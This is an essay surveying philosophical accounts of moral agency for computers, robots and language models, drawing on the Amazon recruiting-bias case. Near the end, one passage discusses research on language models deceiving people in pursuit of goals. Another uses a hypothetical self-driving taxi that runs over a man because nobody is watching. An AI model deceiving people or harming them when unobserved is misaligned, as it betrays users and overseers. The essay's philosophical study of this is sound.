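# Moral Agency in Machine and Computer Ethics: Human-Centred Accounts and Their Limits

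## What a moral agent is, and four ways an account can be centred on humans

A moral agent, in the usual sense, is someone who can rightly be held responsible for their actions. Philosophers long assumed that only people are moral agents. That assumption is now worth examining because programs sort job applications and steer cars, and some of what they do would count as wrong if a person did it. Machine ethics and computer ethics approach the question differently.

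Computer ethics studies what people do with computers. James Moor's *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985) gives the field's classic definition as the analysis of the nature and social impact of computer technology, together with the formulation and justification of policies for its ethical use. Moor thought the field's typical problem begins with a "policy vacuum", in which computers let people do something new and either no rule covers it or the old rule fits badly. Often there is an underlying conceptual confusion. For instance, before anyone can write a policy for protecting software, someone has to decide whether a program is the expression of an idea, which copyright protects, or a process, which a patent protects. Moor left the theft of an office computer to general ethics and the law because it raises no such question.

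Machine ethics, which took shape as a field in the 2000s, studies the conduct of machines. Its practitioners want machines to treat people in ethically acceptable ways, and some also want them to work out the right action from principles and cite those principles afterwards. The rules of computer ethics are meant for people who use computers, whereas machine ethicists try to build rules into the machine because it will run for long periods without human intervention. Success would not settle whether machines are moral agents, since a machine might reliably do the right thing without being something anyone could sensibly blame.

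### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

An agent is an entity that acts on its environment. Read literally, this definition includes earthquakes, so every account adds a further condition, and the accounts differ over which one. Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* adds intention. On this view, people and dogs are agents, but trees are not, because a tree grows leaves without performing any act. A manufactured thing that met the same test would be an artificial agent. Unlike dogs, people can also deliberate on reasons.

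On the standard account, a moral agent is an agent that others can hold morally responsible. Himma reports that philosophers generally think two capacities are necessary for this and jointly sufficient. The agent must choose its acts freely, which a person does not do if someone has injected him with a drug that makes him helplessly angry. It must also know right from wrong, which requires concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", a grasp of basic principles, and the ability to notice which facts make a principle relevant and to apply it correctly in clear cases. Brey (2014) describes the traditional notion in nearly the same terms and observes that the tradition reserved it for human beings. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, uses the term more widely, for any agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil.

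A moral patient is an entity that one can wrong or benefit in a way that matters morally. Roughly, moral agents have responsibilities and moral patients have rights. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that patients have rights because harm to them matters. A healthy adult is both an agent and a patient, while a newborn baby is only a patient, because it can be wronged but not blamed. Kant and many Christian writers treated agents and patients as the same class. Animal and environmental ethicists have since argued for a much larger class of patients, but philosophers have done comparatively little to revise the class of agents.

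### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Suppose someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused it, but blame seems out of place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* uses this example to distinguish causal from moral responsibility. Someone is morally responsible for an outcome if they are a fitting target of praise or blame for it. For example, a bystander earns praise for dragging a drowning swimmer to the bank, or blame for walking on when they could have helped.

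Accountability means being required to answer for an outcome. The head of a clinic has to explain to patients why the booking system lost their appointments, even if the fault lay with a supplier and nobody at the clinic did anything wrong. (Floridi again has his own usage: for him an entity is accountable when it is the source of the outcome.)

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it can exist without fault. A manufacturer may have to pay for an injury from a defective part even if it took every reasonable care. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum thought it dangerous to substitute liability for accountability. She argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), that people stop looking once they find someone liable, and nobody else is held accountable. She wanted everyone connected with a malfunction to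 answer for it, even if it caused only lost time and inconvenience.

### The three conditions of responsibility

Most analyses of moral responsibility share at least three conditions. The person must have helped cause the outcome and had some control over events, must have known or been able to consider what the action might lead to, and must have been free to act otherwise. Each condition has a matching excuse, which is that the person had nothing to do with the outcome, couldn't have known what would happen, or had no choice.

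Computers make all three excuses easier to offer. An example for causation is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, traced them to software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, overconfidence and inadequate follow-up of accident reports, and found it hard to blame any single person. Any one of these failures alone might not have killed anyone.

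What people can be expected to know changes with experience. An early computer worm spread out of control because it copied itself much faster than the programmer who released it had expected. Few people would accept that as an excuse today, when it is common knowledge what worms do, but it is less clear that he was negligent at the time.

As for freedom, in several countries software now largely decides applications for student loans and social benefits. The officials citizens meet have little left to decide, and the discretion has moved to the managers and computer experts who turned the law into code.

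Philosophers usually phrase the conditions for moral agency in terms of a *person*. This wording may be a habit from a time when there were no other candidates, or being a person may itself be a requirement. Critics who call the usual accounts "anthropocentric" are objecting to something like this, but the word covers several different objections.

### Four claims under one word

An account of moral agency can be centred on humans in at least four ways:

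- *The human-only claim.* Only human beings are moral agents.
- *The human-standard claim.* The conditions for moral agency come from the capacities of adult humans.
- *The human-traceability claim.* Responsibility for what a machine does must always lead back to human beings.
- *The single-agent claim.* The bearer of moral agency is an individual, not a group or network.

People who hold one of these claims often hold the rest. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) defend the human-only claim in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. They assume that accountability exists to maintain or improve society. It can do that only if penalties work on those held accountable, and if they can understand and negotiate their duties. Many social animals have lasting aversions that a penalty could exploit, but nobody can negotiate with them. Some AI systems can arguably understand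 a text, but an operator can delete or rewrite any aversions they have. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that only humans should count as moral agents, because only adult humans reliably meet both conditions.

The argument draws a conclusion about humans from premises about capacities, so it may not rule out a machine whose motives no operator could alter. Schmitz and Bryson consider this case and answer that such a machine would still make a poor member of a government office. People can hold one another in check because they have roughly equal power and similar motives, whereas digital systems can be scaled and altered in ways that people can't. This is a fair point about bureaucracies, but a weaker reason for denying that the machine is a moral agent at all.

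Other philosophers use humans as the standard for moral agency without claiming that only humans can meet it. John Sullins argued in 2006 that moral agency is not restricted to human beings, then explained what a robot would need for "full moral agency" by comparing it with a human nurse. A robot would qualify if it could carry out a nurse's duties on its own and understood its role and responsibilities in the health care system. Similarly, Himma takes his two capacities from the ordinary practice of blaming and excusing people, and treats it as an open question whether an artefact could have them.

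Conversely, one can accept the human-only claim without deriving it from any list of adult capacities. A believer might hold, for example, that God gave moral agency to human beings alone.

Traceability is independent of both. Someone can hold that no machine is a moral agent and still deny that blame always reaches a person, because in some cases no person meets the three conditions either. Philosophers call such a case a responsibility gap. Schmitz and Bryson reject that outcome for public offices, and want oversight that keeps accountability in the hands of humans, "or at least of legal entities". Including legal entities is a significant concession, because a company is a legal entity, and whether responsibility that stops at a company has reached human beings depends on what one thinks a company is.

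Whether a moral agent must be an individual is a separate question. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) classifies agency along three dimensions: moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. Fourie calls three of the eight combinations conventional, including the adult human as moral agent and the corporation as legal agent. The corporation as *moral* agent is contested. The individual non-human moral agent, a category that would include a robot nurse, is controversial, and he thinks it unlikely that any AI system qualifies.

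In this scheme, whether moral agents must be individuals and whether they must be human are separate questions, so people can disagree about one without disagreeing about the other. Fourie's example is the argument after 1945 over whether the German people collectively bore responsibility for the atrocities of the war. Several commentators thought they did, and H. D. Lewis replied in 1948 that only individuals act and answer for their actions. Both sides were considering only human beings. Fourie counts people taken together as human. On a stricter reading, where every moral agent has to be *a* human being, the claim that only humans are moral agents implies that only individuals are. The reverse doesn't hold on any reading, since a robot nurse would be an individual but not a human.

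Much of the later debate responds to Floridi's complaint about how moral agents are defined. He grants that business ethics has already extended the notion of a moral agent to partnerships, governments and corporations, but he objects that the extended notion keeps two constraints. A moral agent must still be an individual agent, and it must be human-based, which he defines as "either human or at least reducible to an identifiable aggregation of human beings". The people in the aggregation remain the only responsible sources of action, "like ghosts in the legal machine". He thinks that requiring agents to be individuals makes us overlook harms and benefits that arise from many agents interacting, and that requiring them to be human-based makes us overlook artificial agents that do good or evil independently of whoever made them.

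These two constraints do not correspond one-to-one with the four claims. Floridi's "individual" admits a company if it is treated as a single unit reducible to its members, so the constraint really excludes loose networks. "Human-based" combines the human-only claim with traceability. The human standard appears in neither constraint, so a critic could refute both without refuting it. Floridi also rejects the human standard, but he needs a separate argument to do so.

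### Amazon's recruitment program

In 2014 Amazon set out to build software that would review job applicants' CVs and pick the best. Dastin (2018) described the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on the accounts of five people familiar with it. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, made 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location. The team trained the models on CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. The models used about 50,000 terms, and the software rated candidates from one to five stars.

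By 2015 the company had realised that the scores for software developers and other technical posts were not neutral between men and women. The program marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appear more often on male engineers' CVs. On this account, the program picked up the preference from the old CVs, without anyone writing it in as a rule. Amazon edited the programs to treat the offending terms neutrally, but this did not guarantee that they would not discriminate in other ways. The programs also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Executives lost hope, and by the start of 2017 the company had disbanded the team.

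It is unclear whether any applicant lost a job over this. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires, but never relied solely on its rankings. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

Suppose a qualified woman went unnoticed because of her score. Dastin's account includes at least five candidates for responsibility: the program, the engineers who built it, the recruiters who looked at its rankings, the executives who gave up on it, and Amazon as a company. They meet the three conditions to different degrees.

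The program made a causal contribution, but under the human-only claim it is not a moral agent, whether or not it could know or choose anything. The engineers chose the data and trained the models, but in 2014 they may not have foreseen what the models would learn from a decade of mostly male CVs, and it is an open question whether they should have. Recruiters could have ignored the stars, but nothing in the story suggests that they knew how the program assigned them. The executives could have stopped the project and eventually did. Amazon commissioned and owned the tool, but under the single-agent claim we should look for moral agents among its staff rather than treat the company as one. Anyone who insists on traceability will say that at least one of these people must be responsible, and will have to identify which.

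How much blame people at Amazon deserve may depend largely on when recruiters used the rankings. People there knew about the penalty from 2015, and after making their edits they had reason to suspect that other penalties might appear. Anyone who let recruiters keep consulting the rankings after that could hardly plead ignorance. Dastin does not say when the recruiters' searches took place.

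## Intention and freedom: the standard account and the case against computers

Under the human-only claim, Amazon's program is not responsible, whatever it could do. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, gives a reason for this conclusion in *Computer systems* (2006). She argues that a computer can do nearly everything a moral agent does, but cannot intend to do it. She works from the standard account, which says that moral action is behaviour caused by an agent's own mental states, including a freely formed intention.

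### Johnson's five conditions

On this account, behaviour counts as action, and is open to moral evaluation, if it meets five conditions:

1. The agent has an internal state consisting of mental states such as beliefs and desires, one of which is an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward behaviour and directs it at some state of the world.
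4. The behaviour has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on a moral patient.

Johnson thinks computers can meet all of these except the one about mental states. Suppose Amazon's program gives two stars to the captain of a women's chess club. The stars appear on a screen, and Johnson counts a change in a screen's pixels as outward behaviour. What the model learned from the old CVs caused the rating and directed it at picking out similar ones. If a recruiter sees the rating and moves on to someone with more stars, it has an effect, and the effect falls on the captain, who misses an interview. Whether this ever happened at Amazon is in dispute, but it plainly could have.

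Johnson argues that a computer's states can be "internal" in the relevant sense even though everything in a computer is physical. Brain states are physical too, so on Johnson's view the line between inner and outer is no harder to draw for computers than for people.

That leaves the mental states. What the model learned about good CVs might pass for beliefs, and the target the engineers trained it towards might pass for a desire. Johnson thinks this stretches the word "mental" so far that it is no longer clear what a moral agent is. Her main objection is that the program lacks an intending to act, so its behaviour has causes but no reasons. If a recruiter skipped the captain because he believed two stars meant a weak candidate and wanted to finish by lunch, we can ask whether those were good reasons. The program gave her two stars because the word "women's" lowered her score, and for Johnson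 there is no further question about why it chose to do so.

### The argument from freedom

Johnson thinks computers cannot form intentions because intentions come from freedom. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only an entity that acts, as opposed to merely behaving, can be a moral agent.
2. An entity acts only if it forms an intending to act.
3. An agent's beliefs and desires do not settle whether it forms an intending to act. That depends on its freedom.
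4. Computers do not have the kind of freedom that humans have.
5. So computers do not form intendings to act, and they are not moral agents.

To show that beliefs and desires are not enough, Johnson imagines two men, John and Jack. Both believe that Mary is about to do something reprehensible, want to stop her, and see a gun at hand. John picks it up and shoots, while Jack does nothing. Johnson says that John formed an intending to act and Jack did not, and she attributes the difference to their freedom. She admits this freedom makes human action "somewhat mysterious", but thinks morality would be incoherent without it.

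If John is more impulsive than Jack, his temperament helps to explain the shooting, and a machine could presumably have something like a temperament. If the two men do not differ at all, it is hard to see why the shooting is John's doing and not just bad luck. This is an old problem for incompatibilists, who think nobody can be free or responsible if earlier events fix everything that people do. In the thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen reads Johnson as an incompatibilist and notes that the view is not popular, especially in machine ethics.

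I find the fourth premise weaker still.

Johnson allows that some computers, such as neural networks, may not be deterministic. But she argues that because people and computers have different kinds of bodies, we can't know whether a computer is non-deterministic in the way that matters morally. That is a reason to say we can't tell whether a computer is free, but Johnson draws the much stronger conclusion that computers can never be moral agents on their own. We can't inspect other people's freedom either, and we don't conclude that they lack it.

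### Intentionality without intentions

Johnson still thinks it is a mistake to class computers with rocks and rivers. Computers have no intentions, but they do have intentionality, the philosophical term for being directed at something. An artefact has intentionality, in her sense, because a designer has set it up to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. A search engine, for example, turns typed words into a list of results, although its programmers never specified each list. A stick also responds predictably when someone knocks it against a rock, but it lacks intentionality in this sense because nobody designed it to respond that way.

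Johnson's simplest example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who buried it intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it exploded under a footstep. She therefore refuses to treat the explosion as a natural event. She extends the point to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them, and improves with practice until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. "Even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn," she writes. She thinks people who release such a program without understanding what it will do are taking a risk and should be careful.

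On this view, the Amazon engineers' ignorance of what their models would learn looks less like an excuse. But Johnson also accepts that people are not responsible for consequences they could not foresee, so she can more easily blame the engineers for taking a careless risk than for the particular harm that followed. It is also a stretch to say that they put the penalty for "women's" into the program, because they gave the program a way of learning and it learned the penalty from the CVs.

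Johnson therefore calls computers moral entities but not moral agents. How a designer sets up a program affects what people do and who gets hurt, so the program is open to moral scrutiny. But it only acts together with its designer and user. She worries that calling computers moral agents would draw attention away from designers and users and encourage the idea that technology develops by its own logic, outside human control. This may be a good reason to avoid the label, but it has no bearing on whether a computer could form an intention.

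### The argument from programming

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue that even if robots had every capacity that moral agency requires, they would not be responsible, because of how they came to have their goals. This argument avoids a common reply from roboticists, who tend to answer that they will build whatever capacity a philosopher says is missing into the next generation of robots.

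The argument relies on the philosopher Alfred Mele's work on manipulation. In one of his cases, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he hires brainwashers to erase her competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, endorses her life just as fully. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since they are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, the difference must lie in their histories.

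Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots:

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, in the sense of governing itself by values of its own.
2. An agent is not autonomous if it acts on values that it cannot shed and did not arrange to have.
3. A robot's basic goals come from its designers, and it cannot shed them.
4. So a robot is not morally responsible for what it does.

Unlike Beth, a robot had no earlier values for anyone to erase. Mele addresses this situation by imagining a devil who creates an agent with values it can never shed. He counts the agent as compelled to have these values, even though the devil overrode nothing. Hakli and Mäkelä argued in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) that robots "cannot be morally responsible" because other agents design and program their characters. In 2019 they repeated that robots "are not and will not be" fit to be held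 responsible.

One objection is that people do not choose their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä answer with the story of a boy who takes on the values of his father, a tyrannical soldier, and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing, he starts to question those values, gives them up and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that a robot could do the same.

But people also have values they can't shed. Most parents could not stop caring about their children if they tried, yet we praise and blame them for what they do out of that care. Hakli and Mäkelä can't reply that nobody engineered the parents, because they say that compulsion does not require an agent. If they dropped that claim, their argument would no longer cover a robot whose goals arose through artificial evolution.

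### What compatibilists say about designed agents

Like other compatibilists, Hakli and Mäkelä think people can be free and responsible even if earlier events determined what they would do. But compatibilists disagree about whether an agent's history matters. Harry Frankfurt thought people are responsible for what they do if they identify with the desires that move them, however they came by those desires, and that a manipulator could in principle create a morally free agent. On this view, a suitably reflective robot would be responsible, but so would Beth, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

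Compatibilists who think history matters do not all side with Hakli and Mäkelä either. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* compares another of Mele's cases with an ordinary life. A goddess called Diana assembles a zygote, knowing it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a certain action thirty years later. Bernie is exactly like Ernie, except that his zygote formed in the usual way. Many people feel that Ernie is less responsible than Bernie. But Mele has argued that compatibilists should regard Ernie as free and responsible, and John Martin Fischer, who also thinks history matters, agrees. Nobody overrode Ernie's values, and he can reflect on them and control himself as well as anyone. If Mele and Fischer are right, design alone does not rule out responsibility, and Hakli and Mäkelä have to rely on the claim that robots cannot shed their goals.

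Philosophers who want to excuse Ernie need a relevant difference between him and Bernie. According to *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2*, Marcela Herdova suggests that Ernie is Diana's tool. Diana covertly ensures that he acts as she wants and has an interest in his doing so, whereas nobody uses Bernie this way. Apart from the secrecy, this description of Ernie fits many commercial robots well.

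Gudmunsen proposes a different test, under which an agent is not responsible for an action whose "causal source" is another agent's action. The causal source is the earlier factor with the strongest and most reliable causal connection to the action being judged. Most designed machines would fail this test, but a machine could pass if its behaviour owed more to an evolutionary process than to its designers' choices. A later paper, *Designing responsible agents*, argues that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility.

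### Goals that a machine learns

Much of what current systems do is learned, and their designers often can't predict it. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that a machine needs some goal before it can learn. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward, and a person has to decide what earns that reward. They treat this reward function as a value that the robot cannot get rid of, and argue that it undermines the robot's responsibility for whatever develops from it.

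This argument seems hasty. The dean wanted Beth to have the values she ended up with, but nobody at Amazon wanted a program that marked down women. The engineers chose a general aim and the program learned the preference from old CVs, which looks more like a bad upbringing than brainwashing. Babies are also born with drives they did not choose and could not learn anything without, and we do not usually excuse adults because they started life that way.

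Another reply is that a machine's history affects only some kinds of blame. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, compare Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit, with Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is profit. Each comes across a man lying in a narrow lane at night and runs him over, because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. Travis is ruthless. If a terrible childhood or evil neuroscientists had made him so, it might be unfair to punish him, but he would still be ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues think the same is true of Tesber and that disapproval of it is therefore fitting, though they don't claim that it deserves punishment.

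For this to work, Tesber must have desires. Altehenger and colleagues examine four theories of desire and find that three allow machines to have desires. They rely most on the theory that wanting something means having a learning system that treats signs of it as a reward, and many existing programs have such a system. The fourth theory ties desire to feelings such as pleasure, and they leave open whether machines can have desires in that sense. If they are right, Johnson was too quick to deny computers every mental state, although having a desire does not amount to intending to act.

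Altehenger and colleagues want to avoid blaming toddlers and dogs, who also lack any desire to avoid killing people. They say that a toddler could not easily have had such a desire, whereas a programmer could easily have given one to Tesber. Oddly, their account therefore leaves Tesber open to blame partly because someone else could have rewritten its goals. Schmitz and Bryson, by contrast, took the ease of rewriting a machine's aversions as a reason not to count it as a moral agent.

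### Whether language models have intentions

These arguments now also concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such a model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers, much as John and Jack acted differently despite having the same beliefs and desires.

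Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that this variation amounts to freedom. He argues that responsible agents must be able to commit themselves to what they do, which requires treating their actions as their own and having thoughts that mean something to them. He illustrates the second requirement with a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is merely faulty, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect, and concludes that they lack the kind of free will that responsibility requires.

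Keshet is right about the random draw. An operator can set a model to always pick the most probable token, and nobody would think this setting deprived it of free will. But if a model makes choices at all, it presumably makes them in the calculation that produces the probabilities, so he needs a further argument about that calculation.

Keshet also argues that models learn statistical patterns in text without grasping what the text means. He says that even a model that writes out several lines of reasoning and picks the most consistent one does not recognise any of them as a reason. He bases this largely on how models learn to predict the next token, and he says that sampling plays no part in training. This omits the reinforcement learning that developers now commonly add, in which a model samples whole answers and the training process rewards the successful ones. A training target that doesn't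 include meaning might also still produce a system that grasps it, just as natural selection favours reproduction but produced people who understand things.

He also observes that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. This is better evidence because it concerns what models do. But people also contradict themselves, and researchers can test how well a model reconciles its answers when shown both.

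The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite view in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), that advanced language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from what models can be seen to do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and think it is a mistake to start from the details of the computation. They argue that answering a question implies knowing something, knowledge implies belief, and action implies intention. They leave consciousness out of the argument.

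These inferences are reasonable for people, but a sceptic like Keshet will say that a model only "answers" in the sense that a thermometer "tells" the temperature. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a description of neurons firing would make people look just as mindless. Neither side can settle the dispute by choosing the level at which to describe the system. Even if models have intentions, Johnson would ask whether the models formed them freely, and Hakli and Mäkelä would ask where the underlying goals came from.

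Experiments might help answer the question about goals. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, and asks whether deception by language models is evidence of it. If researchers give a model a goal and it deceives someone in pursuit of that goal, the given goal is enough to explain the deception. According to the paper, no known experiment rules out this kind of explanation and establishes that a model has an objective of its own.

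A goal that persisted across many situations without being mentioned in the instructions would be a natural candidate for the model's own goal. But it would still have come from training, and *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* classes all behaviour that derives from "programmed or trained objectives" as merely artificial agency. On that definition, no experiment could show that a trained model has moral agency.

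## Whether moral agency requires consciousness

Many philosophers think a machine that felt nothing could not be a moral agent, even if it had intentions and goals of its own.

Imagine two care-home robots that behave in exactly the same way. While delivering lunch, each finds an old man groaning on the floor, puts down its trays and helps him up. When a nurse asks why lunch is late, each answers that the man was in pain and couldn't get up alone, whereas the other residents could wait. The first robot felt something like distress at the groans, but the second has never felt anything. If the first robot is a moral agent, is the second one too?

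### What the second robot lacks

The second robot lacks phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when you have a toothache or see a red square. Sentience, in the narrower sense, is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so it covers the toothache but not the square. Access consciousness requires only that a system can use information in reasoning, memory and so on. The second robot has access consciousness, since it used the man's groans to decide what to do and could report them to the nurse.

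An intention can persist while a person is unconscious. Someone who intends to visit her sister on Sunday still intends to do so during a dreamless sleep on Saturday night. Moral understanding is a grasp of why acts are right or wrong, and a newborn can feel hunger without it. The dispute is about whether something can understand morality without feeling anything.

The second robot resembles a philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature physically identical to a person that behaves like one but has no experiences. Philosophers invented zombies to argue that consciousness is something beyond the physical world. The robot example doesn't require that conclusion, because the robots may be built quite differently inside.

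### Why feeling might matter

Himma concedes that his two requirements for moral agency, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong, do not mention consciousness. He thinks they presuppose it, because it is irrational to praise or punish something that cannot feel pride or shame. This argument would exclude the second robot, but it only concerns when praise and punishment make sense. It doesn't show that the robot lacks knowledge of right and wrong, since the robot treated the groans as important and the cooling soup as unimportant.

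Stahl (2004), in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, raises a different doubt, which is whether a robot understands what it says. He defines information as data with meaning and argues that computers process only the data. His example is a man who pushes an old lady off the pavement into the road. To judge him, we need to know whether he was saving her from a reckless skater, doing as she asked, or trying to get her run over. It may also matter whether a bird startled him or whether she reached the other side. The possible facts are endless, and no algorithm can determine in advance which ones are relevant. Stahl thinks people can tell because they take part in such situations and have learned what things mean by growing up among others.

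Stahl applied this to the Moral Turing Test, in which a questioner discusses morality with a hidden person and a hidden machine. The machine passes if the questioner does no better than chance at telling them apart. He expected the computers of his day to fail, but did not claim that no computer could ever pass. A current chatbot told only that someone pushed an old lady into the road can readily list the facts that would matter, so his pessimism is out of date. Someone could still deny that the chatbot understands what it lists, but Stahl's argument is about meaning, so it supports a consciousness requirement only if understanding meaning requires feeling. He suggests that a machine would need a body and emotions to share in human life, but says much less about why it could not learn what words mean without them.

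Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, makes the connection with feeling directly. She imagines creatures that give to charity, protect the vulnerable, and betray and threaten people just as we do, but never feel guilt or sympathy. She denies that they are moral agents, and thinks the same of algorithms, which resemble them in some respects. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
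2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value things.
4. So only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can be a moral agent.

Véliz follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act morally. When people consider doing something, they imagine the pleasure or pain it would cause, and remembering their own pain makes them flinch. A system that feels nothing has at most a list of "values", perhaps with numerical weights. Véliz imagines a woman asking a moral zombie, which behaves like a moral agent but feels nothing, to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie stops, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She thinks an agent must have some sense of what pain is like, though it need not have felt the particular pain in question, since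 someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

Most of the disagreement is over the third premise. Three of the four theories of desire that Altehenger and colleagues considered allow desires without feelings. If the second robot can want the man to be comfortable, it is hard to see why it can't value his comfort.

Some of Véliz's other points are more about the algorithms of 2021 than about sentience. She says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it differently, but people now regularly get chatbots to change their answers by arguing with them. She also warns that a program follows proxies for morality, so one told not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. This is a good objection to crude rules, but it doesn't distinguish between the two robots, because they behave alike and the first would refuse as well.

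### Semler's four capacities

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a team building a robot to be a moral agent, with any capacity except consciousness. She argues that the team could succeed even if we don't loosen the definition of a moral agent. She defines a moral agent as something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. She says it needs four capacities: action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

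Like Johnson, Semler thinks that acting requires beliefs, desires and intentions, but she argues that none of these has to feel like anything. For example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and takes her passport to Zurich, though she has no feeling of believing it. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, and this desire needn't involve any feeling either. Intending something is largely having a plan. Some philosophers tie desire to pleasure, but Semler replies that any pleasure caused by satisfying a desire is separate from the desire itself.

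Kaitlyn and Thea, however, are conscious people. Kaitlyn can call her belief to mind whenever she likes, and a state that could never enter anyone's experience may not be a belief at all. Semler answers that anyone who thinks only conscious intentions count has to explain why, and may have to say that conscious people fail to act as moral agents whenever they act without awareness. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a driver who brakes without noticing could have consciously noticed, whereas the second robot could never consciously notice anything. But the objector still has to explain what the mere possibility of experience adds to a belief that already functions without it.

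Semler takes having a concept, including a moral one, to mean being able to use it accurately and appropriately, which is more than repeating a word. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. A person can have the concept of sandpaper without having touched any. Pain is harder, since part of the concept is what pain feels like. Semler thinks we use another part of the concept when we think about other people's pain, and that this part is enough for knowing our obligations. The second robot can know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that it affects how they behave, and that causing it is bad.

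The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno thinks that nobody can fully grasp the concept "morally wrong" without moral emotions. He compares someone who lacks them to a blind woman whose device tells her the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She could draw most of the conclusions about colours that sighted people do, but could not grasp why certain colours make people calm or happy. Semler replies that the woman still has the concept of red, and could learn that blue calms people and even which brain processes are responsible. This seems right about the blind woman, but she knows from experience what it is like to be calm, and the second robot doesn't.

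Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts: noticing morally relevant facts, treating them as reasons, and being able to change course because of them. Suppose Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would hurt nobody. He has to notice that someone would get hurt, count this against the short way, and be ready to choose differently if the facts were different. A system could do all of this without feeling anything. Semler thinks it acts for a moral reason if it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and helps for that reason.

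Véliz would say that a moral agent must also feel the pull of a reason. Semler accepts that feelings usually guide people's moral decisions and often make them quicker and more accurate. But she argues that people also decide when they feel no pull or feel pulled both ways, and that they sometimes have to act against what they feel. She also doesn't think that moral motivation requires feeling. Most philosophers reject the idea that people do everything for their own pleasure, and a robot that gets no pleasure from anything might have more desires about others than about itself.

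The two robots are a problem for Véliz. Distress may have helped to move the first robot, but something in the second had the same effect, since it put down the trays just as promptly. She has to say that only the first robot responded to a reason, because it felt distress, even though the feeling makes no difference to what either robot does or would do. That position is possible, but the foot-stepping case doesn't establish it, because someone who doesn't already share her view can say that the zombie moved because the woman was in pain.

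Semler's argument is weakest on moral understanding. She borrows an account from the philosopher Alison Hills, on which someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, do the same for similar cases, and work backwards from the verdict to the right reasons. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling. The second robot gave the nurse a good explanation, and we can suppose it would also have explained correctly why it should not stop for a man groaning at the football.

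Some philosophers think that understanding morality also takes empathy, and cite psychopaths as evidence. Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone else feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it with them. Psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, and she concludes that moral agency depends on the affective kind. Semler replies that psychopaths may understand morality well and not care, which would still make them moral agents, though bad ones. They also have trouble governing their own behaviour, which could explain why they respond poorly to reasons. Véliz thinks psychopaths cannot appreciate moral reasons, but they are sentient, so their case can't show whether something that had never felt anything could appreciate those reasons.

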